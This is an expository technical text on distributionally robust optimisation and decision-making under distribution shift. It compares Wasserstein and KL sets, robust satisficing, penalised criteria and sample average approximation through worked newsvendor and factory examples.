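A certificate can satisfy every condition and still be useless if the loss is discontinuous. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example that amounts to a factory that never runs late but would pay a fine of 1 for any delay. A Wasserstein set of radius $\varepsilon$ around its perfect record includes the case where the factory is always late by $\varepsilon$. The certified fine is therefore 1 for every positive radius, although the true fine is 0.

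### The price of many dimensions

The exponent in $\varepsilon_N$ makes the radius shrink very slowly when there are many uncertain quantities. Halving the radius takes 4 times as much data for one product, about 1,000 times as much for ten products and about $10^{15}$ times as much for fifty.

The rate is slow because data are sparse in high dimensions. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, a typical point is about half a unit from the nearest of 1,000 samples. Turning the empirical distribution into a continuous one requires moving most of the probability at least that far. In three or more dimensions, a Wasserstein set with a much smaller radius would fail to cover some such distributions, so a better proof could not reduce the radius much.

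But the planner may not need coverage. The certificate is true as long as the set contains some distribution under which the chosen decision's expected loss is at least as high as its true expected loss. With a linear loss, such a distribution is easy to find. Take a portfolio of $m$ assets whose loss is minus its return. Let $\mu$ be the true vector of mean returns and $\hat\mu$ the average in the data, and shift every recorded return by $\mu-\hat\mu$. The shifted data have the true mean, so every portfolio has its true expected loss under them. They are also within $\|\mu-\hat\mu\|$ of the original data. A set with that radius therefore gives a true certificate for every portfolio, even if it doesn't contain the true distribution.

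If each return has standard deviation $\sigma$, this distance is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{m/N}$. Quadrupling the data halves it, whatever the number of assets. Nonlinear losses need a longer proof because their expected value depends on more than the mean, but later guarantees that avoid the dimension problem also rely on the fact that a set of distributions can bound the expected loss without containing the true distribution.

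Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves describe the radius from step 3 as over-conservative, partly because the certificate may hold even when coverage fails and partly because the constants are loose. In practice, they advise planners to tune the radius on the data instead. This usually gives a less pessimistic decision, but the four steps above then no longer prove that the certificate is reliable.

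### In what sense is DRO optimal?

Van Parys and colleagues also give up coverage. They look for the least pessimistic estimate of cost at a given level of reliability, among all continuous rules that turn the observed frequencies of outcomes into a cost estimate for each decision. Disappointment occurs when the true expected cost is higher than the estimate. They require its probability to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$ as the number of samples $N$ grows, for every decision and every true distribution, where the planner chooses the rate $r$.

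One rule gives the lowest estimate for every decision and every possible data set. It is the worst-case expected cost over a KL set of radius $r$,

$$\max_P\Big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,Z)]\ :\ \sum_i \hat p_i\log\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\le r\Big\},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the observed frequency of outcome $i$. Nothing in the question required a worst case, so it is surprising that the answer is one.

The proof uses Sanov's theorem, which implies that if the true distribution is $P$, the chance of seeing frequencies close to $\hat P$ is about $e^{-ND}$, where $D$ is the divergence in the formula. Suppose another rule gave a lower estimate than the worst case for some frequencies $\hat P$. Then some distribution $P$ with $D$ below $r$ would have a true cost above that estimate. If $P$ were the true distribution, data resembling $\hat P$ would appear with probability about $e^{-ND}$, which falls more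 slowly than $e^{-rN}$, so the rule would underestimate the cost more often than the requirement allows.

The empirical distribution is the first argument of this divergence, so the set includes distributions that give probability to outcomes not yet observed. Van Parys and colleagues note that much of the earlier literature made it the second argument, which restricts the worst case to outcomes already observed and may exclude many distributions that could have produced the data.

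For small $r$, the estimate is roughly the sample average plus $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the cost. With a year of records, $e^{-rN}$ equals 5% when $r$ is about 0.008. If demand can only be 70, 100 or 130, and each has occurred equally often, the estimated profit falls from 610 to about 579 for an order of 130 papers, and from 600 to about 581 for an order of 100. The smaller order now looks better because its profit varies less.

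The rule is optimal only in the sense that it gives the tightest estimate for its level of reliability. The resulting decision need not have the lowest expected cost. The theorem assumes independent samples from the true distribution and a finite list of possible outcomes that the planner knows in advance, so any outcome missing from the list is still outside the set.

The optimality result concerns only the rate at which disappointment becomes rare as the sample grows. For a finite sample and $k$ possible outcomes, Van Parys and colleagues prove that the probability of disappointment is at most $(N+1)^k e^{-rN}$. With 365 days of data and three possible demands, reducing this bound to 5% requires a radius of about 0.057, seven times the radius needed if the bound were $e^{-rN}$ alone. If demand could be any whole number from 0 to 130, the required radius is about 2.1. A set that large includes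 distributions that put 88% of the probability on a demand the vendor has never seen. The bound is probably very loose, but a planner who wants a proven guarantee from one year of data has to either work with only a few possible outcomes or accept a very cautious decision.

### Why more data cannot fix a shift

All these guarantees assume that the samples come from the distribution that the decision will face. Suppose instead that they come from an old distribution, $P_{\text{old}}$, and that demand now follows $P_{\text{new}}$, at a distance $s=W_1(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{old}})$ from it. By the triangle inequality,

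$$W_1(P_{\text{new}},\hat P_N)\ \ge\ s-W_1(P_{\text{old}},\hat P_N).$$

With probability at least $1-\beta$, the old distribution is less than $\varepsilon_N$ from the data. If the planner also has enough data to make $\varepsilon_N$ smaller than $s/2$, where $s$ is the distance between the old and new distributions, then the new distribution is more than $\varepsilon_N$ from the data and outside the set. So with $\beta = 0.05$, a set that has at least a 95% chance of covering the old distribution has at most a 5% chance of covering the new one.

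An ordinary confidence interval for the newsvendor's mean demand shows this effect. Suppose that past demand had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and that the mean has just fallen to 95. More past data narrows the interval around the old mean, which makes it less likely to contain the new one. A 95% interval from 30 days of past data is about 21 papers wide and still contains the new mean about 85% of the time. With a year of data, the interval is about 6 papers wide and contains the new mean 11% of the time. With 1,000 days, it contains the new mean about once in 2,000 tries.

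Adding $s$ to the radius solves the problem in principle, since a set of radius $\varepsilon_N+s$ covers the new distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$. But the planner must get $s$ from somewhere other than the old data. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the newsvendor that subtracts separate allowances for estimation error and shift from the certified profit. The first vanishes as data accumulate, but the second does not depend on the sample size. At the newsvendor's prices, the allowance for shift is about 4.2 for each customer by which demand has moved. If every day's demand falls by 20, the vendor has to subtract at least 84 even with unlimited data.

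Their year of drinking-water sales, in which a 95% interval from one month contained the next month's mean in only 2 of 11 cases and its variance in 1, suggests that shifts of this kind can be routine. If demand had been stable and days independent, nine or more misses for the mean would have had a chance of about four in a million. (This treats the eleven comparisons as independent, which is only roughly right because neighbouring ones share a month.)

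A changing distribution is one possible explanation, and dependence between days is another. Hot weather could raise water sales for a week at a time, and an interval that treats those days as independent would be too narrow. The interval for the variance also assumes that demand is normally distributed. The series shows that a standard 95% interval can fail most of the time on real sales data, but it covers only one product, so it can't show how common the problem is. Whichever explanation is right, the data did not provide the independent samples from the right distribution that step 1 requires.

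Sometimes the planner's own decision causes the shift. In Yu and Basciftci's example, a company chooses where to open facilities, and a new facility raises demand nearby. Demand records from before it opened come from the wrong distribution, and the right one depends on which site the company picks. Yu and Basciftci therefore let the centre of the ambiguity set depend on the decision. In their tests on facility location and on shipment planning with pricing, models that ignored this dependence performed worse under various settings. Their method still needs a correct account of how the decision affects demand.

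Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general. They therefore assume the planner knows something about the new distribution, such as a range for one of its averages. Their method finds the distribution closest to the data in KL divergence among those consistent with this knowledge, and builds a DRO set around it.

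Suppose the vendor knows that a recession will reduce mean demand from 100 to 90 or less. Starting from equal weights on demands of 70, 100 and 130, the method gives them weights of about 51%, 30% and 18%. Sutter and colleagues prove that the probability that the true expected loss exceeds the resulting certificate falls exponentially with the number of samples, much as in the result of Van Parys and colleagues. The proof assumes that the new distribution is the closest one consistent with what the planner knows. If the recession instead took away 10 customers every day, the mean would also be 90, but the guarantee would not apply, because demands of 60, 90 and 120 are not a reweighting of 70, 100 and 130.

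### Can data reveal a bad set?

Planners usually tune a radius by cross-validation. They hide part of the data, compute a robust decision for each candidate radius from the rest, and keep the radius whose decision performs best on the hidden part. This works well against sampling error. But the hidden part comes from the old distribution too, and Liu and colleagues warn that cross-validation can therefore work poorly when the distribution shifts. It may even favour a radius that is too small. Gotoh and colleagues observe that a robust decision is not guaranteed to beat the nominal one on average in new data, and that any gain is likely to be small. A planner who scores each radius only by average performance will therefore see little reason to pick a large one.

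Testing on later data is better. Eleven monthly checks of the water sales were enough to show that a set built from the previous month's interval was unreliable. A long run of successes would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that demand had been stable so far.

Goodness-of-fit tests check whether data are consistent with a proposed distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that a Wasserstein set can be read as all the distributions that such a test would not reject, with the radius as the rejection threshold. A planner can use the test to discover that a nominal model fits past data badly, but a good fit gives no information about whether the future will resemble the past.

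The economists Evan Anderson, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a related way to choose the radius, using detection-error probabilities. A hypothetical statistician receives $N$ observations and knows that they come from either the nominal model or one particular alternative, with equal chance. The statistician picks the model that makes the data more likely. If that choice would often be wrong, the statistician cannot reliably tell the two models apart, and the planner should keep the alternative in the set.

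For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\delta$, the probability of error is $\Phi(-\sqrt N\,\delta/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=30$ and a month of data, the statistician would confuse means of 100 and 95 about 32% of the time, and means of 100 and 80 about 3% of the time. A vendor who protects against every mean with an error probability above 10% would allow for a difference of 14 customers after a month and 4 after a year. This is a sensible way to decide which models are still plausible given past data. But the range shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, as a confidence interval does, so it has the same weakness when demand changes.

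Gotoh and colleagues object to fixing a confidence level such as 95% in advance, because the choice depends on neither the data nor the purpose of the decision, and there is no reason to expect it to give good results. They would use worst-case sensitivity, their measure of how fragile a decision is to model error, to choose both the type of uncertainty set and its radius. The planner first identifies which errors would most damage the nominal decision, then chooses a type of set that targets them.

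This is a better way to decide where to be cautious, but sensitivity measures how much harm an error would do, not whether it will occur. Suppose the vendor has a year of stable records and a rival plans to open a stand across the street tomorrow. The vendor can work out that losing 20 customers a day would reduce profit by up to 200, but no test on last year's sales could show that the rival is coming.

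## Which methods are built to promise something outside the set?

An ordinary robust method chooses a decision by its worst case inside the set. A planner can then use the Lipschitz bound to find how fast the guarantee weakens outside the set, but the bound does not affect the choice. Globalised robust counterparts, robust satisficing and penalised criteria account for losses outside the set when choosing the decision. All three limit the loss to a base level plus an allowance that grows with the distance between the truth and the planner's model.

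### Allowing violations that grow with distance

Aharon Ben-Tal and several co-authors proposed the globalised robust counterpart, which uses two sets. The inner set $\mathcal U$ contains normal conditions, and the larger outer set $\mathcal U'$ contains everything that could physically happen. For a limited resource, the plan must satisfy

$$\sum_j a_jx_j\ \le\ b+k\cdot\mathrm{dist}(a,\mathcal U)\qquad\text{for every } a\in\mathcal U'.$$

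The distance is zero inside $\mathcal U$, so the plan must stay within the limit $b$ in normal conditions. Outside $\mathcal U$, it may exceed the limit by up to $k$ for each unit of distance.

In the factory example, each of the 100 jobs lasts between 1.8 and 2.2 hours. Suppose the planner regards any total up to 205 hours as normal, measures distance by the hours above 205, and wants overtime to be at most half that distance ($k=0.5$). If hard metal makes every job take 2.2 hours, the total is 220 and the distance is 15, so the factory may work at most 7.5 hours of overtime and must reserve the other 212.5. With $k=0$ it would have to reserve all 220 hours, and with $k=1$ only 205.

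Ding, Huang and Wang (2020), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework*, extend the idea to probability distributions. If a plan should normally satisfy $\mathbb E_P[g(x,Z)]\le 0$, they require

$$\mathbb E_P[g(x,Z)]\ \le\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal P}H(P,Q)\qquad\text{for every } P\in\mathcal P',$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the inner set, $\mathcal P'$ is the outer set and $H$ is a measure of distance that is zero only when $P=Q$. The guarantee needs no further proof, because it is the constraint itself. It covers only distributions in the outer set, so a planner who leaves out something physically possible has no guarantee if it happens. It is also empty wherever $H$ is infinite, since the plan may then violate the constraint by any amount.

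Ding and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce conservatism. It cuts the reserve from 220 hours to 212.5 for a planner who would otherwise have protected against the whole outer set, but adds 7.5 hours for one who would have protected against only the inner set.

### Fixing a target

The planner has to choose $k$ in a globalised counterpart. In robust satisficing, which Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou introduced, the planner chooses an acceptable expected loss $\tau$ instead, and the method finds the decision with the smallest $k$. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, write it as

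$$\min_{x,\,k\ge0}\ k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb E_P[\ell(x,Z)]\ \le\ \tau+k\,d(P,\hat P)\quad\text{for every } P,$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal distribution and $d$ is a distance such as $W_1$. Since the constraint covers every distribution, it also covers the true one, $P^*$. The expected loss is therefore at most $\tau+k\,d(P^*,\hat P)$.

The newsvendor whose records show demands of 70, 100 and 130 equally often can earn at most 610 on average. Long, Sim and Zhou suggest setting the target a fixed percentage below nominal performance. At 10% below, the vendor's target is a profit of 549.

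When $k$ is below 10, the worst case for a day with recorded demand $v$ is either that demand stays at $v$ or that it falls to zero, which adds an allowance of $kv$. Profit plus allowance is then $\min(10q,kv)-3q$. This is the ordinary newsvendor's profit with every demand multiplied by $k/10$, so the best order is $13k$ instead of 130, and its average is $61k$ instead of 610. A target of 549 gives $k=9$ and an order of 117 papers. If true demand is at distance $d$ from the records, the vendor earns at least $549-9d$ on average.

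The vendor cannot set a target above 610, because at $\hat P$ the distance is zero and there is no allowance to make up the difference. Even a reachable target may have no finite $k$ that works. The factory that has never run late but would pay a fine of 1 for any delay is an example. With a target of 0.5, a delay of $\varepsilon$ requires $k$ to be at least $0.5/\varepsilon$, and no finite $k$ is large enough for every positive $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with $W_1$ when the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, because $k$ then never needs to exceed $L$.

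### Penalising distant models

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues begin with a set $\mathcal Q$ of "structured" models, which the planner has some substantive reason to take seriously. They also consider every other distribution, but add a penalty that makes distant ones count for less. If $u(x,Z)$ is the payoff from decision $x$, its score is

$$J(x)=\min_P\Big\{\mathbb E_P[u(x,Z)]+\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}c(P,Q)\Big\},$$

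where $c(P,Q)$ is the penalty for moving from $Q$ to $P$. The planner chooses the decision with the highest score. Because $J(x)$ is a minimum over all distributions, it cannot exceed the value of the expression at the true one. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_{P^*}[u(x,Z)]\ \ge\ J(x)-\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}c(P^*,Q).$$

If one of the structured models is correct, the penalty is zero and the expected payoff is at least $J(x)$. Making the penalty infinite outside $\mathcal Q$ turns the criterion into maximin. Formenti notes that maximin treats all distributions in the set alike and excludes the rest.

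The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had earlier studied the case of a single model $Q$ and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. The criterion, known as multiplier preferences, then has a simple formula:

$$J(x)=-\lambda\log\mathbb E_Q\big[e^{-u(x,Z)/\lambda}\big].$$

A smaller $\lambda$ makes it cheaper to move away from $Q$, and so expresses less trust in it.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues justify the general criterion with axioms. In the version with KL penalties, they first rank one option above another only if its multiplier score is at least as high under every structured model. This leaves many pairs unranked, because which option scores higher depends on the model. Comparing options by their lowest score across the models is a cautious way to rank the remaining pairs.

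For the vendor with three recorded demands and $\lambda=500$, the best order is 100 papers, with a score of about 579. If demand is actually 70 on half of days, 100 on a quarter and 130 on a quarter, the divergence from the records is 0.059. The guaranteed profit is then $579-500\times0.059$, or about 549.5, and the true profit is 550.

This guarantee is nearly exact, but it disappears if demand takes a value that isn't in the records, because the divergence is then infinite. If demand is 40 instead of 70 on 5% of all days, the order of 100 still earns 585 on average, but the formula gives no lower limit.

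### A penalty for the newsvendor

Liu and colleagues apply the penalised criterion to Scarf's vendor, who believes that demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 30. They measure distance with $W_2$, the square root of the smallest average squared distance over which one has to move probability. The vendor solves

$$\max_q\ \min_P\ \Big\{\mathbb E_P[\pi(q,v)]+\alpha\,W_2(P,\mathcal A)^2\Big\},$$

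where $\mathcal A$ is Scarf's set and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight.

The solution is easier to understand one day at a time. If demand falls by $\delta$ customers on a day when all of them would have bought a paper, profit drops by $10\delta$ but the penalty adds $\alpha\delta^2$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the most damaging fall is 50 customers, which lowers profit by 500 and adds a penalty of 250. The net effect is the same as losing 25 customers with no penalty. The vendor should therefore use Scarf's formula with a mean of 75 instead of 100. In general, for price $p$,

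$$q_\alpha=q^*-\frac{p}{4\alpha},$$

where $q^*\approx113.1$ is Scarf's order. This holds for weights above about 0.062. Below that, the order shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, down to zero.

With $\alpha=0.1$, the order is 88.1 and the guaranteed profit is $387.5-0.1s^2$, where $s$ is the distance from the true demand distribution to Scarf's set. If mean demand falls to 80 with the same standard deviation, $s=20$. The table compares this order with Scarf's and with the order for a weight of 0.209, which gives the highest guarantee at $s=20$. The fifth column shows each order's worst case over all demand distributions with $s$ up to 20.

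| Order | Profit, normal demand, mean 100 | Profit, normal demand, mean 80 | Worst case, mean 80 and deviation 30 | Worst case, $s$ up to 20 | Guarantee from the formula at $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113.1 (Scarf) | 595 | 440 | 403 | 388 | 362.5 |
| 101.1 ($\alpha=0.209$) | 583 | 454 | 419 | 395 | 395 |
| 88.1 ($\alpha=0.1$) | 547 | 452 | 421 | 384 | 347.5 |

(The formula for Scarf's order is the Lipschitz bound, $562.5-10s$.)

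If the mean falls to 80 and demand is normal, the order of 88 earns 12 more than Scarf's, but it earns 48 less if the mean stays at 100. To earn more on average, a vendor choosing between these two orders would pick 88 only if they thought the fall was more than about four times as likely as no change. The order of 101 is better than 88 in both cases.

Each formula gives only a lower limit on profit, and a low limit may just be loose, so the higher figure for Scarf's order (362.5, against 347.5 for the order of 88) doesn't show that it is the better order. A weight of 0.1 is best suited to a shift of about 42 customers, where it guarantees 212 and the Lipschitz bound guarantees only 144.

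Exact worst cases are a better basis for comparison, but the result still depends on which demand distributions the vendor considers. If demand is certain to have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 30, the order of 88 has the better worst case, 421 against 403. If the true distribution may lie anywhere within 20 customers of Scarf's set, the order of 88 has a slightly worse worst case, 384 against 388. That larger set includes distributions in which the mean falls less but the standard deviation rises, and a high-margin seller then wants more stock. A fair comparison of two decisions requires the worst case of each over the same set of plausible distributions.

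Liu and colleagues also show that under a penalty, a higher price can lead the vendor to order less. If the price doubles to 20 and the weight stays at 0.1, Scarf's order rises from 113 to 129, but the penalised order falls from 88 to 75. They take this as a sign that ambiguity and misspecification call for different responses, but it may only reflect how they define the weight. A fixed weight $\alpha$ is a fixed amount of money per squared customer, so when each lost sale costs more, the penalty does less to limit falls in demand. If the weight rises in proportion to the price, the amount subtracted, $p/4\alpha$, stays constant and the vendor orders more as the price goes up.

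### Can the vendor choose the weight?

The theorem that Liu and colleagues prove for finite samples gives a formula for the weight. Suppose the vendor estimates the mean and standard deviation from $N$ independent samples of a light-tailed distribution, and that future demand follows another distribution at $W_2$ distance $s$ from it. Let $p$ be the price and $c$ the cost, and let $\varepsilon_N$ be an allowance for estimation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The theorem sets

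$$\alpha=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{p(p-c)}{\varepsilon_N+s^2}}$$

and states that, for large enough $N$ and with a chosen probability, expected profit is at least

$$\Pi_\alpha-\frac12\sqrt{p(p-c)\,(\varepsilon_N+s^2)},$$

where $\Pi_\alpha$ is the best value of the penalised objective. (If the expected shift is very large, the weight is zero and so is the guarantee.)

With unlimited data and $s=20$, the weight is 0.209, as shown in the table. The penalised objective is then about 479, and subtracting 84 gives 395. The shift also lowers the objective itself, from 562.5 to 479, so the total reduction is about 8.4 for each customer by which demand moves.

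The proof wrongly adds the squared distances for estimation error and for the shift, because the triangle inequality holds for distances, not for their squares. If the estimated mean is 5 too high and demand then falls by 20, the truth is 25 customers from the estimated set. The squared distance is 625, but the proof allows for only $25+400=425$. Adding the distances before squaring fixes the argument and, in this case, lowers the guaranteed profit by about 37. The main conclusion still holds, because the loss from a shift still does not vanish with more data.

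A larger practical difficulty is that the formula for $\alpha$ contains $s$, which cannot be learned from past data. This mattered in the retail experiment. For the drinking water, the nominal order earned \$3.19 a day after a moderate change in demand and \$3.24 after a large one. The penalised order earned up to 17% more in the first case and 82% more in the second, but only with the weight that proved best in the test month. Choosing the weight by cross-validation on the earlier month did about as well as Scarf's order, which gained 8% and 36%. In the moderate case, one method that also used a few observations from the new month did slightly better than cross-validation, and another did slightly worse.

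The test on 100 products is more informative, because it used three weights fixed before each comparison. The averages below combine the paper's separate figures for products on which the penalised order won and those on which it lost.

| Weight | Products on which the penalised order beat both others | Average profit, penalised | Average profit, nominal | Average profit, Scarf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
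| $p/100$ | 28% | 10.7 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| $p/20$ | 81% | 12.3 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| $p/10$ | 69% | 11.5 | 10.7 | 10.2 |

The middle weight earned about 14% more than the nominal order. The smallest weight did slightly worse than the nominal order. In the main formula, the three weights reduce Scarf's order by 25, 5 and 2.5 units, whatever the price. A reduction of 25 units is probably far too much for a product that sells slowly, so a weight that works for one product may be useless for another.

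The penalised order is also never larger than Scarf's, so it protects only against changes that make a smaller order better. Liu and colleagues show a case where demand rose modestly and the penalised order earned less than Scarf's at every weight they tried.

### Is satisficing better than DRO?

Supporters of satisficing, such as Li and colleagues, report that it is less sensitive to tuning than DRO. Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, add that DRO gives no guarantee when the true distribution is outside its set. They also report that satisficing did better than DRO on three machine-learning tasks, including classification when the mix of categories changes and learning from data in which some categories are rare.

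The two methods are closely related, however. For a given rate $k$, let

$$m(k)=\min_x\max_P\big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,Z)]-k\,d(P,\hat P)\big\}$$

be the lowest penalised loss. Satisficing finds the smallest $k$ for which $m(k)\le\tau$, then uses the decision that achieves it. So it is a penalised criterion in which the planner sets the weight indirectly, by naming a target. Yan and colleagues prove this for the KL divergence, where the penalised loss is

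$$\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell(x,Z)/\lambda}\big].$$

This is Hansen and Sargent's formula, written for losses instead of payoffs.

DRO with radius $r$ fits the same pattern. When $d$ is convex in $P$ (as $W_1$ and the KL divergence are), Lagrangian duality replaces the limit on distance with a penalty of $k$ per unit of distance, and the certified loss is $V=\min_k\{m(k)+kr\}$. If $k_r$ is the rate that achieves this minimum, the DRO decision is also the satisficing decision for the target $\tau=V-k_rr$. If the loss is also convex in the decision, then $m$ is convex and every useful rate is optimal for some radius, so the reverse holds too.

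For example, the vendor with three recorded demands orders 100 papers with any of a KL penalty weight of 500, a target profit of 579 or a DRO radius of 0.044, so the guarantee outside the set is also the same. DRO certifies a profit of 557 at its radius, but the order also earns at least $579-500D$ at any finite divergence $D$. Yan and colleagues are therefore right about the certificate that DRO reports but not about the decision, which has a guarantee outside the set whenever the guaranteed profit falls at a finite rate as $D$ grows.

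Whether a planner tunes the radius or the target can still matter in practice. With the $W_1$ distance, the vendor orders 130 papers for any radius below 61 and none for any radius above it. At exactly 61, every order from 0 to 130 has the same worst-case profit of zero. Lowering the target instead reduces the order smoothly from 130. The orders between 0 and 130 are therefore DRO solutions only at a radius of exactly 61, and a planner who tuned the radius would almost certainly never find them. This supports the claim that satisficing is easier to tune.

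In this example, accepting a lower target weakens the vendor's guarantee. An order of 130 guarantees a profit of $610-10d$, while the satisficing order of 117 guarantees $549-9d$, which is lower for every distance $d$ below 61. At 61, both guarantees reach zero.

The order of 117 may still be the better choice. If 20 customers disappear every day, it earns 449 and the order of 130 earns 410. If nothing changes, it earns only about 4 less than the order of 130. A vendor who expects demand to fall would prefer it, but neither guarantee accounts for that expectation.

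The equivalence can fail for neural networks because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Satisficing may then reach solutions that are not optimal for DRO at any radius. Yan and colleagues' better results could come from such solutions, from easier tuning, or from the algorithm they designed to solve their model. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to tune both methods equally well and compare them at matching targets and radii.

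## How do methods that average over scenarios fare when the generator is wrong?

Many planners collect or simulate a large number of scenarios and choose the decision with the best average result, without computing a worst case. This method, called sample average approximation, uses the scenario-average objective with equal weight on each of the $N$ scenarios.

For the newsvendor, one more paper earns 7 if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering if its chance of selling is above 30%. The vendor therefore orders the 70th percentile of demand across the scenarios.

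### Real and simulated scenarios

As $N$ grows, the decision approaches the best one if the scenarios are independent draws from the distribution that will apply tomorrow, but if they come from a model, it approaches the best decision for that model.

Suppose a simulator draws demand from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, but true demand has mean 80. The vendor's order will usually fall between 108 and 124 with 100 simulated days, and between 115 and 116.5 with 10,000. The best order for the true distribution is 96, so the extra scenarios only make the vendor more certain of a wrong answer. That answer costs 20 a day more than the best order, whereas an order based on 100 days of real records would cost only about 1 a day more on average.

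### The optimiser's curse

Averaging also tends to make the chosen decision look better than it is. Suppose the vendor can rent one of two pitches, and each would really earn 500 a day. The vendor's estimate for each pitch is equally likely to be 50 too high or 50 too low, independently of the other. The vendor picks the pitch with the higher estimate, which is 550 unless both estimates are low. The higher estimate averages $\tfrac34\times550+\tfrac14\times450=525$, so the vendor should expect to earn 25 a day less than estimated. With ten such pitches, the highest estimate is almost always 550.

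In general, let $\hat\pi(x)$ be the estimated profit of decision $x$ and $\pi(x)$ its true expected profit. If every estimate is right on average, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_x\hat\pi(x)\big]\ \ge\ \max_x\mathbb E\big[\hat\pi(x)\big]\ =\ \max_x\pi(x).$$

On average, the forecast profit of the chosen decision is therefore at least as high as the profit of the best possible decision, and the chosen decision cannot earn more than the best one.

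Drawing more scenarios reduces the errors that come from having too few, but not those that come from the simulator. When the simulator is wrong, a longer list of options is more likely to include one whose value it greatly overestimates. Planners often check a decision on fresh scenarios, which removes the optimism due to sampling. But if those scenarios come from the same simulator, the check cannot reveal the simulator's own errors.

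### Fit a model, or use the data directly?

A planner with real data can still choose to put a model between the data and the decision. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three methods:

- Direct use of the data, which is sample average approximation with real scenarios.
- Fit-then-optimise, in which the planner picks the model parameters that make the data most likely and then finds the best decision under that model.
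- Integrated fitting, in which the planner works out the decision that each parameter value would recommend, scores those decisions on the data, and keeps the parameter whose decision does best.

They measure each method by its regret, here the extra expected cost compared with the best decision for the true distribution.

If the model class contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Fit-then-optimise does best, followed by integrated fitting and then direct use of the data. In large samples this ordering holds for the whole distribution of regret, so fit-then-optimise is the least likely to exceed any given threshold. Near the best decision, regret is roughly proportional to the squared error in the parameters. Fit-then-optimise estimates them by maximum likelihood, which has the smallest possible variance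 in large samples (the Cramér–Rao bound) and so gives the smallest regret.

If the model class does not contain the truth, the ranking of the methods reverses. Optimising directly on the data still reaches zero regret in the limit. Integrated fitting converges to the best decision among those that are optimal under some parameter value, which may not be the best decision overall. Fit-then-optimise converges to the decision that is optimal under the model closest to the truth in KL divergence. This decision cannot be better than the one from integrated fitting and is often worse.

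To test this, Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated a seller of five products who pays 1 for each unsold unit and 5 for each unit of unmet demand. Demand for product $j$ was normal with mean $3j$ and standard deviation 1. The seller's model gave product $j$ a mean of $j\theta$, with $\theta$ to be estimated. In the misspecified version, the model used standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the five products. Over 50 repetitions with 10 to 50 samples, the methods ranked as the theory predicts in both versions. A portfolio problem with two assets gave the same rankings.

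The lowest achievable cost in this problem is about 7.5, and their formulas give roughly the following regrets.

| Method | Regret with 50 samples, correct model | Regret with unlimited data, wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Fit-then-optimise | 0.015 | 7.6 |
| Integrated fitting | 0.03 | 6.8 |
| Direct use of the data | 0.17 | 0 |

Fitting saves about 2% of the cost when the model is correct, but doubles the cost when the standard deviations are wrong. Integrated fitting helps only a little, because it can adjust only one parameter, $\theta$. The seller orders far too much of product 1, but lowering $\theta$ enough to fix that would cut the order for product 5 by five times as much.

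These standard deviations are badly wrong, so the example favours using the data directly. That method works poorly when the decision must depend on other information, such as the weather forecast, because a rule that can treat every recorded day separately can fit the past perfectly and still give no guidance for a new day. Old sales records are also a wrong generator if demand has changed.

### When the model is only slightly wrong

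The 2023 result implies that, with unlimited data, the smallest flaw in a model reverses the ranking. But a planner with a month of records needs to know how large a flaw must be to reverse it.

Suppose true demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. The newsvendor estimates the mean from $n$ days of data but wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 20. The resulting order is about 5.2 papers too low on average. Near the best order, expected regret is approximately

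$$0.058\times(\text{variance of the order}+\text{bias}^2).$$

Fit-then-optimise has a variance of $900/n$ and a squared bias of about 27.5. Direct use of the data has roughly zero bias but a variance of $1563/n$, because a percentile is harder to estimate than a mean. Fit-then-optimise does better until about day 24, after which direct use of the data does better. If the vendor had assumed a standard deviation of 27, fit-then-optimise would do better until about day 270.

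Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, develop a general theory of this trade-off in which the model's error shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Fit-then-optimise has the lowest regret when $\alpha$ is above 1/2, where the model's error is small compared with the noise in the data, and direct use of the data has the lowest regret when $\alpha$ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, fit-then-optimise has the lowest variance, direct use has the lowest bias, and integrated fitting is in the middle on both, so the method with the lowest regret depends on the problem.

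The kind of error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that a small error does almost no harm if it resembles a change in the model's parameters, because fitting them to data corrects for it. The vendor who estimates the mean from data can correct a wrong initial guess about the mean, but not a wrong standard deviation that the model holds fixed.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares the two fitting methods at finite sample sizes. Integrated fitting never has the higher limiting regret, and its regret approaches that limit at rate $1/n$. Under misspecification, the regret of fit-then-optimise generally fluctuates around its own limit by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Fit-then-optimise can have an advantage only in the smaller $1/n$ term. When the model is nearly right, this advantage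 makes very large regrets less likely.

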